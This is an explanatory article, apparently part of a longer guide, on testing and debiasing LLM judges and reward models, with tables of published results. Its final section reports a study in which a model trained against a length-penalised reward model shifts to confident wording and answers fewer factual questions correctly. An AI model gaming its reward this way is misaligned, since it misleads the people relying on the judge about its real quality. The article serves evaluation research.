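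The company should run the full set again whenever the model, the prompt or the rubric changes. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that even adding an unrelated rule to the rubric can change a judge's verdict. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the same rule within a much longer set. The inconsistencies almost always went in this lenient direction, and they became more common as the set of rules grew.

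A judge's failures in ordinary use are a good source of new questions. A single failure may be due to chance, so the developer should write several questions with the same pattern. These should be kept in a separate group because they come from one judge's mistakes. The developer should also keep a core of older questions unchanged, except those whose correct answer has changed, so that results can be compared over time.

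### What published guidance recommends

Google published advice on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), the advice is to test whether the judge gives the same score on repeated runs, compare it with human experts using measures that correct for chance, and use several judges.

All three are useful, but they cannot replace a stress set. A biased judge can give the same verdicts every time, and *The Stability Trap* (2026) adds that stable verdicts can hide unstable reasoning. Correcting for chance does not add conflict pairs to a sample that has too few. Two judges can also agree because they share a bias. For example, four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.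 This reduces redundancy in a panel, but it can't expose a preference that every judge shares.

The guidance mentions biases towards longer answers and towards one position, but as Lagonsin describes it, none of its three parts involves adding a cue to an answer and checking whether the verdict changes. Its advice to give each criterion to a separate judge could still reduce some biases, because polished writing is then less likely to raise the score for accuracy. Liao and colleagues' results offer some further support, since their judges were stricter with one rule at a time.

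Google also warns that a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the sample is good. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, 14 judges recognised over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right on about 89% of a sample that was 90% valid, but only about 60% of one that was half valid.

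Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 labelled examples, with more bad outputs than good ones, and suggests a target of 85% agreement. In *Build an expert judge*, from the same site, experts label the examples and refine the rubric until their agreement reaches a kappa of at least 0.61. The next step is to measure how many bad outputs the judge catches and how many of its objections are correct.

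Both guides finish with a test on new examples, 20 in the basic version and 15 to 20 in the expert one. This can catch a prompt that works only on the examples used to write it, but it can't establish the judge's accuracy. A judge that gets 17 of 20 right meets the 85% target, yet its true accuracy could plausibly be from 64% to 95%. The guides' "stress test" draws random samples from the same labelled examples, so it shows how much the score depends on particular items but can't reveal a bias that no item tests.

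The closest published example to the company's two sets comes from MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that look for unsafe or poor-quality outputs. At first only 0.6% of their flags were correct, so staff had to read about 167 flags to find one real problem. After the team softened the rubrics, chose a model for each judge, and had judges flag an output only when several runs all failed it, the share of correct flags rose to 49%.

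The team checked these changes with two synthetic sets, one to measure how often the judges raised flags and the other to confirm that they still caught egregious failures, which they did in every case. The second set is a sensible precaution, since a judge that never flags anything would score perfectly on the first. But requiring every run to agree makes flags rarer by design, so the judges may now miss more of the subtle failures, which neither set tests for.

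### Changing the prompt after a failure

The versions of each item help the developer choose a repair. If the judge fails on the original, it probably needs a reference answer or a stronger model. If harmless edits and repeated runs change its verdicts as often as the cue does, the problem is noise. *The Stability Trap* recommends using ordinary code for anything a program can verify, which could include an exact date. Formatting cues are also easy to remove before the judge sees them, which Soumik recommends for comparisons between models.

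If the cue itself causes the failures, the developer can change the judge's instructions. Soumik tested a combined method in which the judge scores five criteria, reasons step by step and compares the answers in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie. The table gives accuracy in percent with the plain prompt and with the combined method.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, combined |
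|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

The method helped Llama on ordinary comparisons but hurt it on LLMBar. At least part of the drop comes from ties, which always count as mistakes on LLMBar. Claude's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points on MT-Bench, but its preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered that preference to 0.49. A developer who checked only agreement with people would have chosen the combined method and kept the bias.

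Yin and colleagues tried two more direct methods. One adds a warning about the suspected bias to the judge's prompt. In the other, self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, checks whether the bias influenced it, and then decides again. Some of the results follow, in percent. For position bias, the figure is the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers changed places.

| Judge and cue | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
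|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, citations | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, citations | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B, citations | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B, length | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, position | 80.0 | 83.9 | 78.2 |

Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and cue. The warning improved 13 and made seven worse, though mostly by less than a point. Some of the small gains may be noise, since Claude's position consistency with self-debiasing was 91.8% in one comparison and 92.6% in another.

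The warning worked better than self-debiasing for citations. Claude got 106 verdicts wrong with the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them, and self-debiasing corrected 28. When Claude reviewed its own verdict, it often recognised that the citation was invented but still decided that bias had not affected its verdict. The developer also needs to name the likely biases in the review prompt. A review that asked only about "any systematic bias" raised Claude's accuracy on citations by 2.0 points, compared with 5.6 when the prompt described all seven biases in the study.

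In the three new tests, however, the cue is always on the wrong answer. A judge would score well on them if the warning made it penalize every citation, so the company should run the version with the cue on the better answer before adopting the warning.

### Training the judge on misleading answers

A company that trains its own judge can add conflict pairs to the training data. Park and colleagues made 8,504 such pairs in 2024. For some, GPT-4 answered a similar question instead of the original. For the others, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part. The researchers removed pairs that two judges both got right, then added the rest to about 268,000 ordinary preference records.

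They trained a judge with and without the new pairs. They also used the pairs to train a second version of an existing reward model, then merged it with the original. The table gives percent accuracy on EvalBiasBench.

| Suspected bias | Judge, ordinary data | Judge, with new pairs | Reward model, original | Reward model, with new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 76.5 | 85.3 | 41.2 | 82.4 |
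| Concreteness | 92.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.9 |
| Empty reference | 34.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| Content continuation | 83.3 | 95.8 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Nested instruction | 29.2 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 83.3 |
| Familiar knowledge | 75.0 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 58.3 |
| All | 66.3 | 85.0 | 71.3 | 77.5 |

The judge improved on all six types. The reward model improved overall but got worse on three. Two of those drops are only two verdicts each. The third, on familiar knowledge, is eight of 24 verdicts and doesn't show in the 77.5% total. It is harder to dismiss, even though it comes from only 12 pairs.

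Park and colleagues acknowledge that training on counterexamples can create the opposite bias. GPT-4 wrote about 88% of the bad answers in the new pairs, so a model could learn to reject GPT-4's style as well as its errors. They therefore recommend the pairs only as a supplement to other data.

### Retesting every cue after a repair

Fixing one bias can strengthen another when a judge's scores train a model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Reward-V2 and subtracted a penalty for length:

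adjusted reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs each. The penalty made the answers shorter, as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused these effects. If length had been the only thing tested, the repair would have looked successful.

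Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the model could no longer raise its reward through length, so it used confident wording instead. Short answers also leave less room for caveats and reasoning, which could produce some of the same effects. The penalty was heavy, and a milder one might do less damage. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowered the reward by 8 points, nearly as much as the average gap of 9.15 points that Zhou and colleagues measured between better and worse answers for this reward model.

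After any repair, the company should therefore rerun every cue, the harmless edits, the real quality changes and the held-out set. If the judge only grades answers, these tests show whether the repair has made another known bias worse. They are not enough for a judge used to train models, because the trained model may produce answers unlike any in the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a repair has succeeded or has moved the problem elsewhere, even if the correct rewards are known.

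They also recommend testing which answers the repaired judge encourages, using at least two different models. A developer can do this before any training by having each model write, say, 16 answers to every question and having the old and repaired judges each pick the best one. If the repaired judge's picks are shorter but also more confident, more flattering or less accurate, the repair needs more work. If the developer then trains a model with the judge, people should label a sample of the new model's answers, and the developer should add that sample to the held-out data.
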